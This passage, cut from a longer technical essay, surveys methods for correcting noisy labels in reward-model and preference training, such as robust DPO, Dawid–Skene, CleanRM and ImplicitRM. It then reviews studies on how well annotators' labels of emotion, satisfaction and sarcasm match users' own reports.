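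The drawback of the subtraction is that the term −0.5ℓ(s,1) on a "frustrated" label has no lower limit, so a network large enough to memorise single labels can reduce its loss indefinitely by becoming more and more certain. An alternative, forward correction, adjusts the prediction instead of the loss. If the model predicts that a share p of users are satisfied, forward correction converts this to the expected share of "satisfied" labels, ν + (1 − μ − ν)p, and compares that with the label using ordinary cross-entropy.

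Both corrections depend on accurate error rates. If ν is 0.3 but the developer assumes it is 0.2, the estimated share of satisfied users is 66%, which is no more accurate than the raw labels. If the developer assumes it is 0.4, the estimate falls to 52%.

A reward model may not need the correction under this kind of noise. Without it, a reply that satisfies a share p of users gets a score of 0.3 + 0.6p. As with uniform errors, better replies still score higher, and a weaker drift penalty can offset the smaller differences between scores. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which deals with telescope data, makes the general point that a model can learn the right ranking from noisy labels and that only the decision threshold needs correcting. With these error rates, a developer who keeps replies with a predicted satisfaction above 50% would keep every reply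 that satisfies more than a third of users.

### Finding the error rates

*Peer Loss Functions* proposes a loss that does not require known error rates, a requirement it describes as the bottleneck of the approach. The method takes the ordinary loss on each item and subtracts the loss from comparing one random item's prediction with another random item's label. A model that always predicts "satisfied" matches the randomly paired labels as well as the correctly paired ones, so it gains nothing. The loss therefore rewards agreement beyond chance, much as kappa does. When noise is class-conditional and the classes are equally common, the model that minimizes this loss is also the best on clean labels.

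Other methods estimate the rates from the noisy labels. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) estimates each rate as the lowest predicted probability of the corresponding label in the dataset. In the example, a reply that satisfies nobody still gets 30% "satisfied" labels, so the lowest probability of that label equals ν. Likewise, the lowest probability of a "frustrated" label equals μ. The method then weights each example by the estimated true probability of its label, divided by that label's probability in the noisy data. For an average reply in the example, "satisfied" labels get a weight of 0.91 and "frustrated" labels 1.18, which restores the 60–40 split without negative terms.

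This method works only if the data includes some replies that satisfy every user and some that satisfy none. It suits reward models poorly because they take the reply as input but not the user's reaction, and few replies satisfy all users or none. If the worst reply in the data satisfies 20% of users, the lowest score is 0.42, and the estimated share of satisfied users falls from 60% to 50%.

A developer also cannot take the error rates from published tables of how annotators' votes compare with the majority label, such as those for the acted speech in IEMOCAP. These tables resemble transition matrices, but they compare annotators with each other rather than with what the speaker felt, which is the comparison the correction requires.

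### The Dawid–Skene model

When several annotators label each message, their patterns of agreement carry some information about how reliable each of them is. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method for extracting it in 1979, with clinicians' records of patients as their application. They gave each annotator a separate transition matrix and estimated the matrices and the true answers together:

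1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each user's state.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with these guesses. If the vote counts 600 users as satisfied and an annotator labelled 540 of them satisfied, the estimate for that annotator is 90%. The guesses also provide a first estimate of how common satisfaction is.
3. Use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each user was satisfied, given the labels and the estimated reliability of whoever assigned them.
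4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. From the second round on, a user who is 56% likely to be frustrated counts as 0.56 of a frustrated user.

Accounting for each annotator's error rates can reverse a majority vote. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied, and two annotators each label 90% of satisfied users and 40% of frustrated users "satisfied". A third also labels 90% of satisfied users "satisfied", but only 5% of frustrated users. If the first two choose "satisfied" and the third chooses "frustrated", the relative probabilities are 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.049 for satisfied and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.061 for frustrated. The user is 56% likely to be frustrated.

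The model assumes that annotators err independently of each other once the user's true state is given. If two of them misread the same sarcastic messages, their agreement makes both look reliable and makes a third annotator who understood the sarcasm look careless. With only three annotators, the data cannot reveal this problem. Their yes-or-no labels can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers, and the model has seven unknowns (two error rates per annotator and the share of satisfied users), so no data are left over to test the assumption.

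Datasets with several annotators contain such patterns, unlike those labelled by one language model, but standard preference training does not use them. *RE-PO*, a framework for training language models on preferences, is based on the criticism that the usual methods treat all labels as equally reliable even though annotators differ in expertise and effort.

### Corrections for preference pairs

With preference pairs, the only labelling error is to prefer the wrong response, so a single rate ε can replace μ and ν. Many developers train on such pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It derives a score from the policy's own probabilities. The gap between the chosen response y_c and the rejected one y_r is

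$$h = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right]$$

and the ordinary loss is −log σ(h). Label smoothing, a common precaution, mixes in some of the loss for the opposite preference. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply the logic of the 2013 correction and subtract it:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(h) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-h)$$

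$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(h) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-h)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With ε at 0.2, the smoothed loss is lowest at a gap of 1.39, where the predicted probability of the recorded preference is 80%, and training stops widening the gap there. Because of the change of sign, training with the robust loss keeps widening it. At a gap of 2, a pair has a training weight of 0.12 under the ordinary loss and 0.45 under the robust loss. Label smoothing limits the damage from wrong pairs, but the model also learns less from correct ones. The robust loss cancels the effect of the swaps on average, but gives individual wrong pairs more weight.

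Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proved that, for a simplified class of policies, the shortfall from the best policy is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where d is the number of policy parameters and n the number of pairs. At an error rate of 0.2, keeping the same guarantee takes about 2.8 times as many pairs, the same price that Angluin and Laird found for simple yes-or-no labels. In tests on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues, the robust loss withstood noise better than ordinary DPO.

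Other versions do not assume a single error rate for all pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lets the probability of a swap depend on the pair. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) separates wrongly ordered pairs from low-quality data points. Both kinds of error can occur in data drawn from conversations. If a developer mistakes a new question for a rephrased one, the two replies answer different questions and make a bad pair in either order.

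### What injected errors do to reward models and policies

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how much noise a reward model tolerates by swapping the labels on a known share of 160,800 pairs from the helpful-harmless dataset. The smaller of two reward models, with 86 million parameters, lost 0.9 percentage points of accuracy when 10% of the pairs had swapped labels. Its accuracy stayed above 61% at 30% swapped and fell to chance at 50%.

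The average gap between its scores for the better and worse response shrank much sooner, halving when 16% of labels were swapped. For a model with two billion parameters, the gap halved at 33%. The smaller model's figure is roughly what simple arithmetic predicts. If 90% of annotators would prefer one response, the ideal Bradley-Terry gap is 2.2. With 16% of labels swapped, 77% of the recorded preferences favour that response, and the ideal gap falls to 1.2. Accuracy barely changes because it depends only on which response scores higher.

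Wu also had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the model trained on unaltered labels. The benefit of choosing among more replies shrank as label noise rose, and vanished at 50% noise. The reward models' own scores kept rising with the number of replies, even at 50% noise, where they still tended to follow reply length. Because another reward model scored the picks, the test measures how far they depart from the original labels, not from what people want.

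*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a study of reward models trained on graded preferences, reports an average accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark of 0.843 with the original labels, 0.757 when half the labels were random, and 0.532 when all were. Randomizing half the labels is a milder error than swapping half, because some random labels are correct by chance. Shifting the grades systematically did little harm, with accuracy between 0.808 and 0.846, which suggests that a consistently strict annotator is a smaller problem than an erratic one.

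Policies can be more sensitive to label errors. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), which studies learning from comparisons of whole action sequences, some existing methods lost up to 73% of their performance on particular datasets as label error rose from 0 to 20%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained language models on problems with checkable answers and replaced some of the answers with wrong ones. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers grew, with measurable harm at 20–30%. When half the answers were wrong, algorithms designed to be more robust scored 3.1–7.3% below the plain algorithm trained on clean data.

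In that setting, label errors do not average out as they can when training a reward model, because a wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake every time the problem comes up.

### Feedback that users give unasked

Most users leave no clicks, copies or upvotes, so this feedback has gaps that annotators' labels do not. *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) combines a loss that corrects for mistaken feedback with a weight that corrects for missing feedback. The weight is one divided by the propensity, the probability that a user reacts to a given response. If 20% of users react to technical answers and 2% to small talk, each reaction to a technical answer gets a weight of 5 and each reaction to small talk gets a weight of 50, so the weighted data reflect the actual mix of conversations. Policies trained on the resulting rewards improved by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench,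 two safety benchmarks.

Weighting reactions by each response's overall reaction rate does not correct for satisfied and frustrated users reacting at different rates. If a response satisfies 60% of users and frustrates the other 40%, and 5% of the satisfied users react compared with 20% of the frustrated ones, only 27% of the reactions come from satisfied users. The weighting gives all of these reactions the same weight, so the figure stays at 27%. Correcting it requires knowing how the probability of reacting depends on the user's feeling, but nobody observes the feelings of users who stay silent.

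The companion method, ImplicitRM, addresses missing negatives. A user who copies an answer presumably liked it, but a user who does not copy it may have liked it too. In Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, a copy happens only when a user both likes the response and is inclined to act. That makes four groups, of which only one, the satisfied and active users, is visible. One network estimates the probability of liking the response and another the probability of acting. If these are 0.6 and 0.3, the chance of a copy is 0.18, and the uncopied cases divide as follows:

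| User | Calculation | Share of uncopied cases |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, passive | 0.6 × 0.7 / 0.82 | 51% |
| Dissatisfied, active | 0.4 × 0.3 / 0.82 | 15% |
| Dissatisfied, passive | 0.4 × 0.7 / 0.82 | 34% |

An uncopied response then counts as 51% of a positive example and 49% of a negative one. Training alternates between updating these percentages and updating both networks.

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three datasets with explicit ratings, HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, after hiding most of the ratings according to simulated propensities to react. They measured R², the share of the variance in the true labels that the predictions explained. Treating every missing reaction as negative gave 0.12, 0.15 and 0.55 on the three datasets, while ImplicitRM reached 0.31, 0.52 and 0.79. A policy trained on ImplicitRM's rewards scored 0.926 on HarmBench, compared with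 0.838 when missing reactions were treated as negative. ImplicitRM's advantage was largest when few satisfied users reacted. On UltraFeedback, its R² was higher by about 0.65 when 10% of them reacted and by about 0.10 when 90% did.

The proof that the method is unbiased assumes the estimated shares are correct, which the copies alone cannot guarantee. A copy rate of 0.18 could mean that 60% of users like a response and 30% of those act on it, or that 30% like it and 60% of those act on it. The method also treats every positive reaction as sincere, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. If it used messages of thanks instead of copies, it would place a sarcastic "thanks" in the satisfied and active group with complete certainty.

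### Separate error rates for separate items

Natarajan and colleagues' formula still works when μ and ν vary from item to item. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) derives the general version. The rates are hard to find, however, because for any one kind of item a developer observes only the share of "satisfied" labels, which depends on both error rates and the true share of satisfied users. A share of 66% could mean that 60% of users are satisfied and annotators misread 10% of them and 30% of the frustrated users, that 66% are satisfied and annotators made no mistakes, or that 43% are satisfied and annotators misread 40% of the frustrated users but none of the satisfied ones.

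Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a small set of trusted labels to decide between such possibilities. A network first predicts both error rates for each prompt and response. The inversion formula then turns each noisy label into a corrected value, which with rates of 0.1 and 0.3 is 1.17 for "satisfied" and −0.5 for "frustrated". Next, the method matches these items to trusted ones, with a penalty for each match that grows with the distance between the texts and the difference between the labels. It finds the matching with the lowest total penalty and adjusts the error rates to reduce that total further, which gives similar texts similar corrected labels. The reward model then trains on the loss corrected with the adjusted rates.

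SelectiveRM, from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), needs no trusted labels. It matches the reward model's predictions to the noisy labels in a similar way, but excludes the worst-matching part of the data from training. The excluded items are mostly those whose labels contradict the labels of similar items. The share excluded should be about equal to the share of wrong labels.

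The *CleanRM* experiments compare several approaches on labels flipped at rates that varied from item to item, with 5% of the training data held back as trusted. GLC is an older method that uses trusted examples to estimate one transition matrix for the whole dataset. The figures are R², and a negative value is worse than always predicting the average:

| Method | How it treats errors | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
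|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | ignores them | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one rate | same rate everywhere | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| GLC | rate depends on true class | 0.076 | 0.422 | 0.702 |
| SelectiveRM | drops inconsistent labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM | rate depends on item | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

GLC did worse than SelectiveRM even though GLC had trusted labels and SelectiveRM had none, so the wrong assumption about the errors hurt performance more than the trusted labels helped. The gains also carried over to policies. A model trained on rewards from CleanRM scored 0.794 on HarmBench, compared with 0.665 after ordinary reward training.

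The simulated errors were probably easier to correct than real ones. The researchers set the flip rates from another reward model's predictions, so the errors followed features that a network can read from the prompt and response. A misreading of sarcasm depends on the user's next message, which CleanRM's error estimator does not see. Many other studies use even simpler noise. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) note in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that earlier work on detecting noisy preferences mostly tested uniform errors unrelated to what the annotator was looking at.

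The effect of label errors depends on where they fall as well as how many there are. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller reward model reversed its preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the swaps hit the 30% with the largest gaps and 20% when they were random. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) is more reassuring about errors on close pairs, but its theory assumes that annotators err less often as cases become clearer, and at most half the time on the closest ones. Wu reversed every close pair, which trains the model to prefer the wrong response in all of them.

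### Correcting for sarcasm

Sarcasm violates the assumption that clear cases are unlikely to be mislabeled. A user who writes "Great, it broke again" is very clearly dissatisfied, but is also among the most likely to be misread as satisfied.

A class-conditional correction can widen a false gap between equally good kinds of reply if annotators misread sarcasm more often than plain complaints. Suppose, as before, that annotators mislabel 10% of satisfied users and 30% of frustrated ones, but that the 30% is an average of 5% for plain complaints and 55% for sarcastic ones, which are equally common. Code and explanations are also equally common, and each satisfies 60% of users. The other 40% respond sarcastically to code and complain plainly about explanations. Annotators will label 76% of the users who received code as satisfied, and 56% of those who received explanations. Correcting with the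 average rates changes these figures to 77% and 43%. The overall share of satisfied users is then correct at 60%, but the correction has widened the false gap from 20 points to 33. A policy trained on the corrected scores would learn to prefer code even more strongly than one trained on the original labels.

Filtering can also remove correct labels. SelectiveRM relies on correct labels being more consistent with their neighbours than wrong ones, and Pan and colleagues concede that this may not hold when errors form a systematic pattern. If annotators misread most of the sarcasm that one kind of reply provokes, the correct labels are inconsistent with their neighbours, so the filter removes them. Filtering is still useful for errors scattered among mostly correct labels. The Dawid–Skene model helps to discount bots and careless annotators, and label smoothing is a reasonable precaution when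 a developer doesn't know which labels are wrong. None of these methods can distinguish sincere praise from mock praise that most readers misread.

Separate error rates can correct the estimates. With a ν of 0.55 for sarcastic failures and 0.05 for plain ones, the inversion formula returns 60% for both kinds of reply. The correction for the code replies needs about eight times as many labels as would be needed if the labels were perfect, because 1 − μ − ν is only 0.35. The developer also has to sort the conversations first, according to which error rate applies. The user's follow-up message is available at that stage, although the reward model never receives it, so a simple rule such as "praise after a reported failure" could pick out most of the conversations where sarcasm is likely.

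The label error rates have to come from users' own reports, because another round of annotation would repeat the misreading. Estimating an error rate of 55% to within 10 percentage points requires reports from about 95 users who were frustrated and sarcastic. If such users make up a tenth of all users, a random survey would need about 950 replies, while a survey of users who offered praise after a failure would need far fewer.

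## The view that observers share errors that more labels cannot remove

More labels bring a dataset closer to what observers would say on average. If observers tend to misread the same messages in the same way, that average can still be far from what users felt. On this view, shared errors are a bigger problem than modest agreement, because a developer can reduce the effect of disagreement by paying for more annotators, but those annotators will make the same mistakes.

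### The validity ceiling

Suppose again that a rating is a signal plus an unrelated error, where the signal is the reading that observers have in common. Let v be the correlation between this common reading and the user's actual state. If the errors are also unrelated to the user's state, the average of k ratings has the same covariance with that state as the common reading does. The average varies more than the common reading, though, because some error remains in it, and this lowers the correlation to

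$$\mathrm{corr}(\text{mean of } k \text{ labels},\ \text{state}) = v\sqrt{\rho_k}$$

where ρ_k is the reliability of the average, from the Spearman–Brown formula. As k grows, ρ_k approaches 1 and the correlation approaches v, but it never exceeds v.

With the single-rater reliability of 0.30 from Müller and colleagues' film study and an invented v of 0.6, the formula gives:

| Raters per message | Reliability of the average | Correlation with the user's state |
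|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The first four extra raters add 0.17 to the correlation, while all the raters after the twentieth together add 0.03. Even with unlimited raters, the labels account for only 36% of the variance in what users felt. A model that perfectly learned the interpretation raters share would have a correlation of almost 1 with the averaged labels, but 0.6 with what users felt.

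The formula gives a limit on how accurate the labels on individual messages can be. A reward model can still rank replies correctly, as it can with random errors, if misread messages are equally common after every kind of reply. For example, thanks that users give out of habit would then raise all the scores by similar amounts.

A study that also has self-reports can estimate v by dividing the correlation between observers and users by √ρ_k.

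### Emotions in posts, chats and speech

Li and colleagues collected 729 social media posts from 123 Americans, who marked every emotion they thought each post expressed, choosing from the 27 emotions in GoEmotions plus "neutral". Six other people labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models from 2023 and 2024 also labelled the posts.

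The researchers took a majority vote within each group and compared it with the author's own labels. Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. The table below shows precision, recall and F1, averaged across emotions. Precision is the share of a group's labels that the author also chose, recall is the share of the author's labels that the group found, and F1 combines the two.

| Annotators | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with seven broad emotions |
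|---|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| People unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The last column shows that many of the errors confused dissimilar emotions. Merging similar ones, such as joy with admiration and approval, helped, but even the best group reached only 0.54. A vote among three people also leaves a good deal of random error, so a larger human panel would probably have scored somewhat higher.

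It could not have done much better on posts that lacked the necessary information. One author wrote "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove" and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Annotators matched authors almost perfectly when a post contained a cue such as "happy" or "thank you", and did badly when it had no such cue or came from the middle of a Reddit discussion.

Authors reported what their posts expressed, so the study did not measure the further gap between that and what they felt.

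Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, studied a setting closer to a chatbot. They had 179 people discuss 12 invented problems, such as trouble with a flight or an online order, with what they believed was an automated customer service agent. Student workers actually wrote the replies (a setup called a Wizard of Oz experiment) and were told to steer each customer towards a positive, neutral or negative mood. Participants then labelled the emotions in their own messages from the first conversation, and three outside annotators labelled the same 838 messages.

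The annotators agreed well with each other, with an alpha of 0.61, but their average alpha with the participants was 0.21. If the annotators' errors were independent and the participants' labels were correct, the square-root rule would predict about 0.78 instead. Dividing 0.21 by 0.78 gives a v of roughly a quarter. The estimate is rough because alpha for sets of emotions is not a correlation, but it implies that even an unlimited number of annotators would have come little closer to the participants than one did.

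Gratitude is the clearest case of shared error. Annotators agreed on it almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.96. Of the messages that either the participant or an annotator marked as grateful, both marked 28% and the annotator alone marked 56%. Participants therefore marked only about one in three of the messages that annotators labeled as grateful. Labat and colleagues suspect that annotators relied on phrases such as "thank you", which customers also write out of politeness.

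This error may well depend on the reply. Observers found gratitude more often than neutrality only after replies that thanked the customer or offered help offline, for instance by referring the customer to a human. Labat and colleagues suggest that customers may have appreciated the referral, or may have been thanking the agent because the conversation was over. If the second explanation is right, a reward model trained on these labels would learn to reward replies that send customers elsewhere.

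Some of the gap between annotators and participants probably comes from the participants. They had no training in the labels, were playing a role, and labelled their first conversation only after finishing all twelve, which took about an hour and a half.

The gap remains in speech, even though listeners can hear tone of voice. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* tested models trained on observers' labels against speakers' self-reports. It measured concordance, a correlation that also penalises differences in average and spread. Concordance was about 0 for arousal and 0.3 for valence, but the valence figure rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when speakers were talking about something personally significant. A single value of v for all conversations would therefore be misleading. Observers may judge the feelings of a user who has just lost a week's work much better than those of one who is asking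 idle questions.

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people who can see each other. In research on what William Ickes calls empathic accuracy, two people talk on camera. Each then watches the recording, stops it wherever they remember a thought or feeling, and writes it down. Another person watches the same recording and guesses what they wrote at each point, and judges score how similar the guesses are to what was written. By Ickes's account, strangers earn about 20% of the possible points, friends and couples about a third, and hardly anyone more than 60%. These scores can't be compared with accuracy on a satisfied/dissatisfied label, because a guess must match the content of a particular thought. But friends' higher scores suggest that strangers do worse partly because they don't know the person, and adding more strangers would not supply that knowledge.

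Barrett and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on faces in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that people express the same emotion in many ways and a scowl often means something other than anger. Observers who all believe that a scowl means anger will wrongly agree that a person scowling in concentration is angry. The review did not cover text, but "thank you" in a customer service chat seems to mislead observers in a similar way.

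### Agreement reached by discussion

If observers disagreed mostly because of carelessness, discussion should bring their ratings closer to the user's as well as to each other's. Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*. They collected 1,131 conversations in which people at a university asked questions they really wanted answered. Other participants searched the web and replied as if they were an AI system. Users rated their satisfaction with each conversation from 0 to 4.

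Groups of three outside annotators then rated conversations from the user's point of view. Where they disagreed, they reconsidered their ratings twice on their own, first knowing only that there was a disagreement and then seeing the others' ratings. Finally, they met to discuss the conversations. The researchers compared the middle of the three ratings with the user's own:

| Stage | Kappa between observers | Exact matches with the user |
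|---|---|---|
| Independent ratings | −0.13 | 33% |
| After learning that they disagreed | 0.18 | 31% |
| After seeing the others' ratings | 0.40 | 36% |
| After discussion | 0.96 | 35% |

After discussion, the observers went from no agreement to almost complete agreement, but their exact matches with users rose by just over one percentage point. A more experienced annotator who read everyone's reasons and decided alone matched the user 38% of the time, slightly more often than the observers did after discussion.

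The starting figures are lower than the observers' overall match rate, probably because they cover only the disputed conversations. In a separate breakdown of the independent ratings, users gave the same grade as the observers in 62% of the conversations where all three observers agreed, and the same grade as the majority in 48% of those where only two agreed. At least two observers agreed on more than 85% of conversations, so the overall match rate cannot have been as low as 33%. The study is therefore best treated as evidence about hard cases. When observers disagreed, discussion led them to a shared answer that was hardly more likely than their initial ratings to match the user's.

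Users might apply the scale differently, so that one person's 3 is another's 4. To allow for this, Chu and colleagues also took pairs of conversations that the same user had graded differently and checked whether observers preferred the same one. Combining the observers' individual preferences gave the user's choice in 77% of pairs before any revision and 72% after discussion. Another way of combining the ratings gave 71% both before and after. For the many reward models that train on pairs, this extra annotation work would have been useless or slightly harmful.

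The observers' largest errors were also mostly overestimates of satisfaction. Their rating differed from the user's by at least two grades in 33 conversations, and in 29 of these the user was less satisfied. Eight of the 29 users thought the answers were too short to be useful, three thought they were too long, and two complained of slow replies. This is a small sample of extreme cases, and eight of the users gave no reason. But if observers generally tolerate short answers better than users do, a reward model trained on their labels will overrate short answers however many observers it learns from.

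### Intended and perceived sarcasm

Sarcasm is a cleaner test than emotion, because people probably know what they meant by a remark better than they can name what they felt. In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had already posted. The users had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rephrase it sincerely. After quality checks, including a linguist's review of the explanations, 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets remained.

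One Twitter user thanked a writer for being "so entertaining" at a book signing and added "You did not disappoint!" In the explanation, the user said the writer had berated them at the event, which the tweet gives little hint of.

Three crowd workers labelled each tweet in the test set, and the researchers compared the majority vote with the author's intention:

| | Observers perceived sarcasm | Observers perceived none |
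|---|---|---|
| Author intended sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Author intended none | 50 | 322 |

Observers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they considered sarcastic were sincere. Their majority vote still matched the writers' intent on 83% of the tweets, well above chance (kappa = 0.51).

The same figures suggest that the observers often misjudged the same tweets. If three equally good annotators erred independently, each would have to miss about 36% of the sarcastic tweets and misjudge about 23% of the others to produce this majority vote. The kappa between any two of them would then be only 0.12, but the actual kappas were between 0.36 and 0.39.

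Observers and authors may disagree partly about what "sarcasm" means. The linguist classed only 324 of the 777 tweets as sarcasm in the narrow sense of criticism aimed at someone. The rest included irony, satire, exaggeration and rhetorical questions, which some observers may have recognised without calling them sarcastic.

In a second comparison, Oprea and Magdy re-examined an older dataset whose makers had removed tags such as #sarcasm before showing the tweets to annotators. The annotators judged 58% of the originally tagged tweets to be non-sarcastic. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) had earlier analysed part of the same dataset and found that 217 of the 509 tweets that annotators considered non-sarcastic had originally carried such a tag. These figures probably exaggerate how often annotators miss sarcasm, because people may add a tag when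 readers would otherwise miss the sarcasm, and some tagged tweets are about sarcasm rather than examples of it.

Writers often fail to notice that a remark needs a clue to its tone. In five experiments by Kruger and colleagues, reported in *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005), people tended to overestimate how effectively they could communicate by e-mail. The last two experiments suggest that this overconfidence comes from the difficulty of setting aside one's own perspective. Writers "hear" their sentence in the tone they intend and find it hard to imagine reading it without that tone. When a writer leaves out a clue, every reader lacks it, so they share the resulting error.

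Annotators' backgrounds also affect their labels. Oprea and Magdy cite a study in which Indian and American annotators labelled the same American tweets for sarcasm and disagreed more across nationalities than within them. A developer who recruits all annotators in one country may get high agreement partly because the annotators share cultural assumptions that some users do not. Adding annotators from the users' countries could remove that part of the error, because only annotators with the same background share it.

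### The objection that self-reports are fallible

All these comparisons treat the user's own report as the correct answer, but it may be wrong. People forget, choose labels carelessly, and give polite answers. Li and colleagues judged that 9.2% of the labels people gave their own posts had no reasonable basis in the text. They kept these labels because nobody else can verify what the person felt. Removing a self-report because it doesn't fit the text would also mean assuming that observers are right.

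Random error in self-reports lowers the measured correlation in the same way as random error in observers' ratings. If ρ_self is the reliability of the self-reports, a study will on average find

$$r_{\text{measured}} = v\sqrt{\rho_k\,\rho_{\text{self}}}$$

With a v of 0.6, unlimited observers and a self-report reliability of 0.7, the measured correlation would be 0.50. Treating 0.50 as v would underestimate the observers' accuracy.

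This correction can explain a moderate gap but is unlikely to explain the largest ones. In the customer service experiment, the estimate of v was about a quarter before correcting for errors in the self-reports. If the true figure were 0.9, the self-reports' reliability would have to be about 0.08, which is almost pure noise. Some noise is likely, given the participants' lack of training and the long delay. But they confirmed anger, annoyance and neutrality more often than several other labels, which pure noise would not readily explain.

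Self-reports can also have systematic errors. A user may insist that everything is fine while typing obviously furious messages, and the observers could then be right. Whether this counts against self-reports depends on what the developer wants to predict. If the target is the rating users would give if asked, their answer is correct by definition, apart from slips. But if the target is an inner state that users may misjudge, neither self-reports nor observers' labels are a reliable standard, and a low correlation between them does not show which is wrong.

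### Narrower questions and more context

Observers can track users well when the question is narrow enough. In *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues (2019) had eight people pursue 30 set goals with Alexa. For half of these goals, the users rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5. Three annotators then listened to the recordings, including what the user said next, and rated how far each response had met the user's goal. Across 950 exchanges, the annotators' ratings correlated at 0.94 with each other, and their average correlated at 0.76 with the users' ratings.

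At that level of agreement, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.98, so v is about 0.77. Random error by the annotators caused almost none of the remaining gap, and a hundred more annotators would have gained about 0.01.

For the other half of the goals, users and a different group of annotators used an older scheme that asked them to judge the whole interaction so far at every step. The annotators' ratings correlated at 0.26 with each other and 0.36 with the users' ratings. *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas, 2019) gives slightly lower figures for the same experiment, 0.20 and 0.32. If both correlations with users are based on the average of three annotators, either pair of figures implies a v of about 0.5. More annotators could therefore have raised the older scheme's correlation with users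 to only about 0.5, below the 0.76 reached by asking a different question.

The second paper also shows that observers' labels can help predict users' own ratings. Ten people rated whole conversations with the assistant, and a model predicted whether each person was satisfied. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 79% when the researchers added predictions from another model trained on annotators' ratings of single responses.

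Both tests involved very few users, and the assistant's tasks were unusually easy to judge. Anyone listening can tell whether it played the right song or cancelled the right appointment, and users' satisfaction probably depended mostly on that. Annotators have much less evidence for judging whether an explanation was too long or a compliment was sincere.

Agreement in Chu and colleagues' study also rose when they merged the grades into "satisfied" and "not satisfied". Users then agreed with unanimous observers in 91% of conversations, compared with 62% on the five-point scale. Some of that increase is automatic, because two categories leave less room for disagreement. When the observers were split, the user agreed with the minority 36% of the time. A developer who kept only unanimous labels would therefore have a much more accurate dataset, but it would leave out the difficult conversations.

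A model with more context might read users better than people do. Human annotators usually see a short excerpt, whereas a language model can read a user's entire history with an assistant and check whether the code failed. This extra information could raise v itself, which adding annotators who see the same excerpt cannot do. But when Li and colleagues told their language models the author's age, gender and race, the typical F1 score for a post stayed at 0.40. Knowing what had happened to the author would probably have helped more, since the missing facts in the worst cases were about events and earlier messages.

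Language models also share errors with one another. In Li and colleagues' study, the five models, from three companies, agreed unanimously on 84% of decisions, compared with 70% for the human annotators. The people who wrote the posts labelled 6.3% of them neutral, often despite emotional wording, but the models' majority vote labelled only 0.1% neutral, or about one post in the whole collection. A sixth model of the same generation would probably have voted the same way.

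## The view that disagreement is information to keep

The fourth view, which researchers call perspectivism, holds that a developer who stores only the majority label discards information about the message or the people who read it. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021), an early statement of this view, recommends preserving annotators' different answers, partly so that a dataset doesn't present the majority's opinion as objective fact. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) adds that merged labels often misrepresent a population even when the annotators are diverse. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) distinguishes weaker and stronger versions of perspectivism. In the weak version, a developer may weight annotators unequally but still ends up with one label per item. In the strong version, a model learns the whole spread of answers and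 how it depends on who is answering.

### Opinions about a text and guesses about a user

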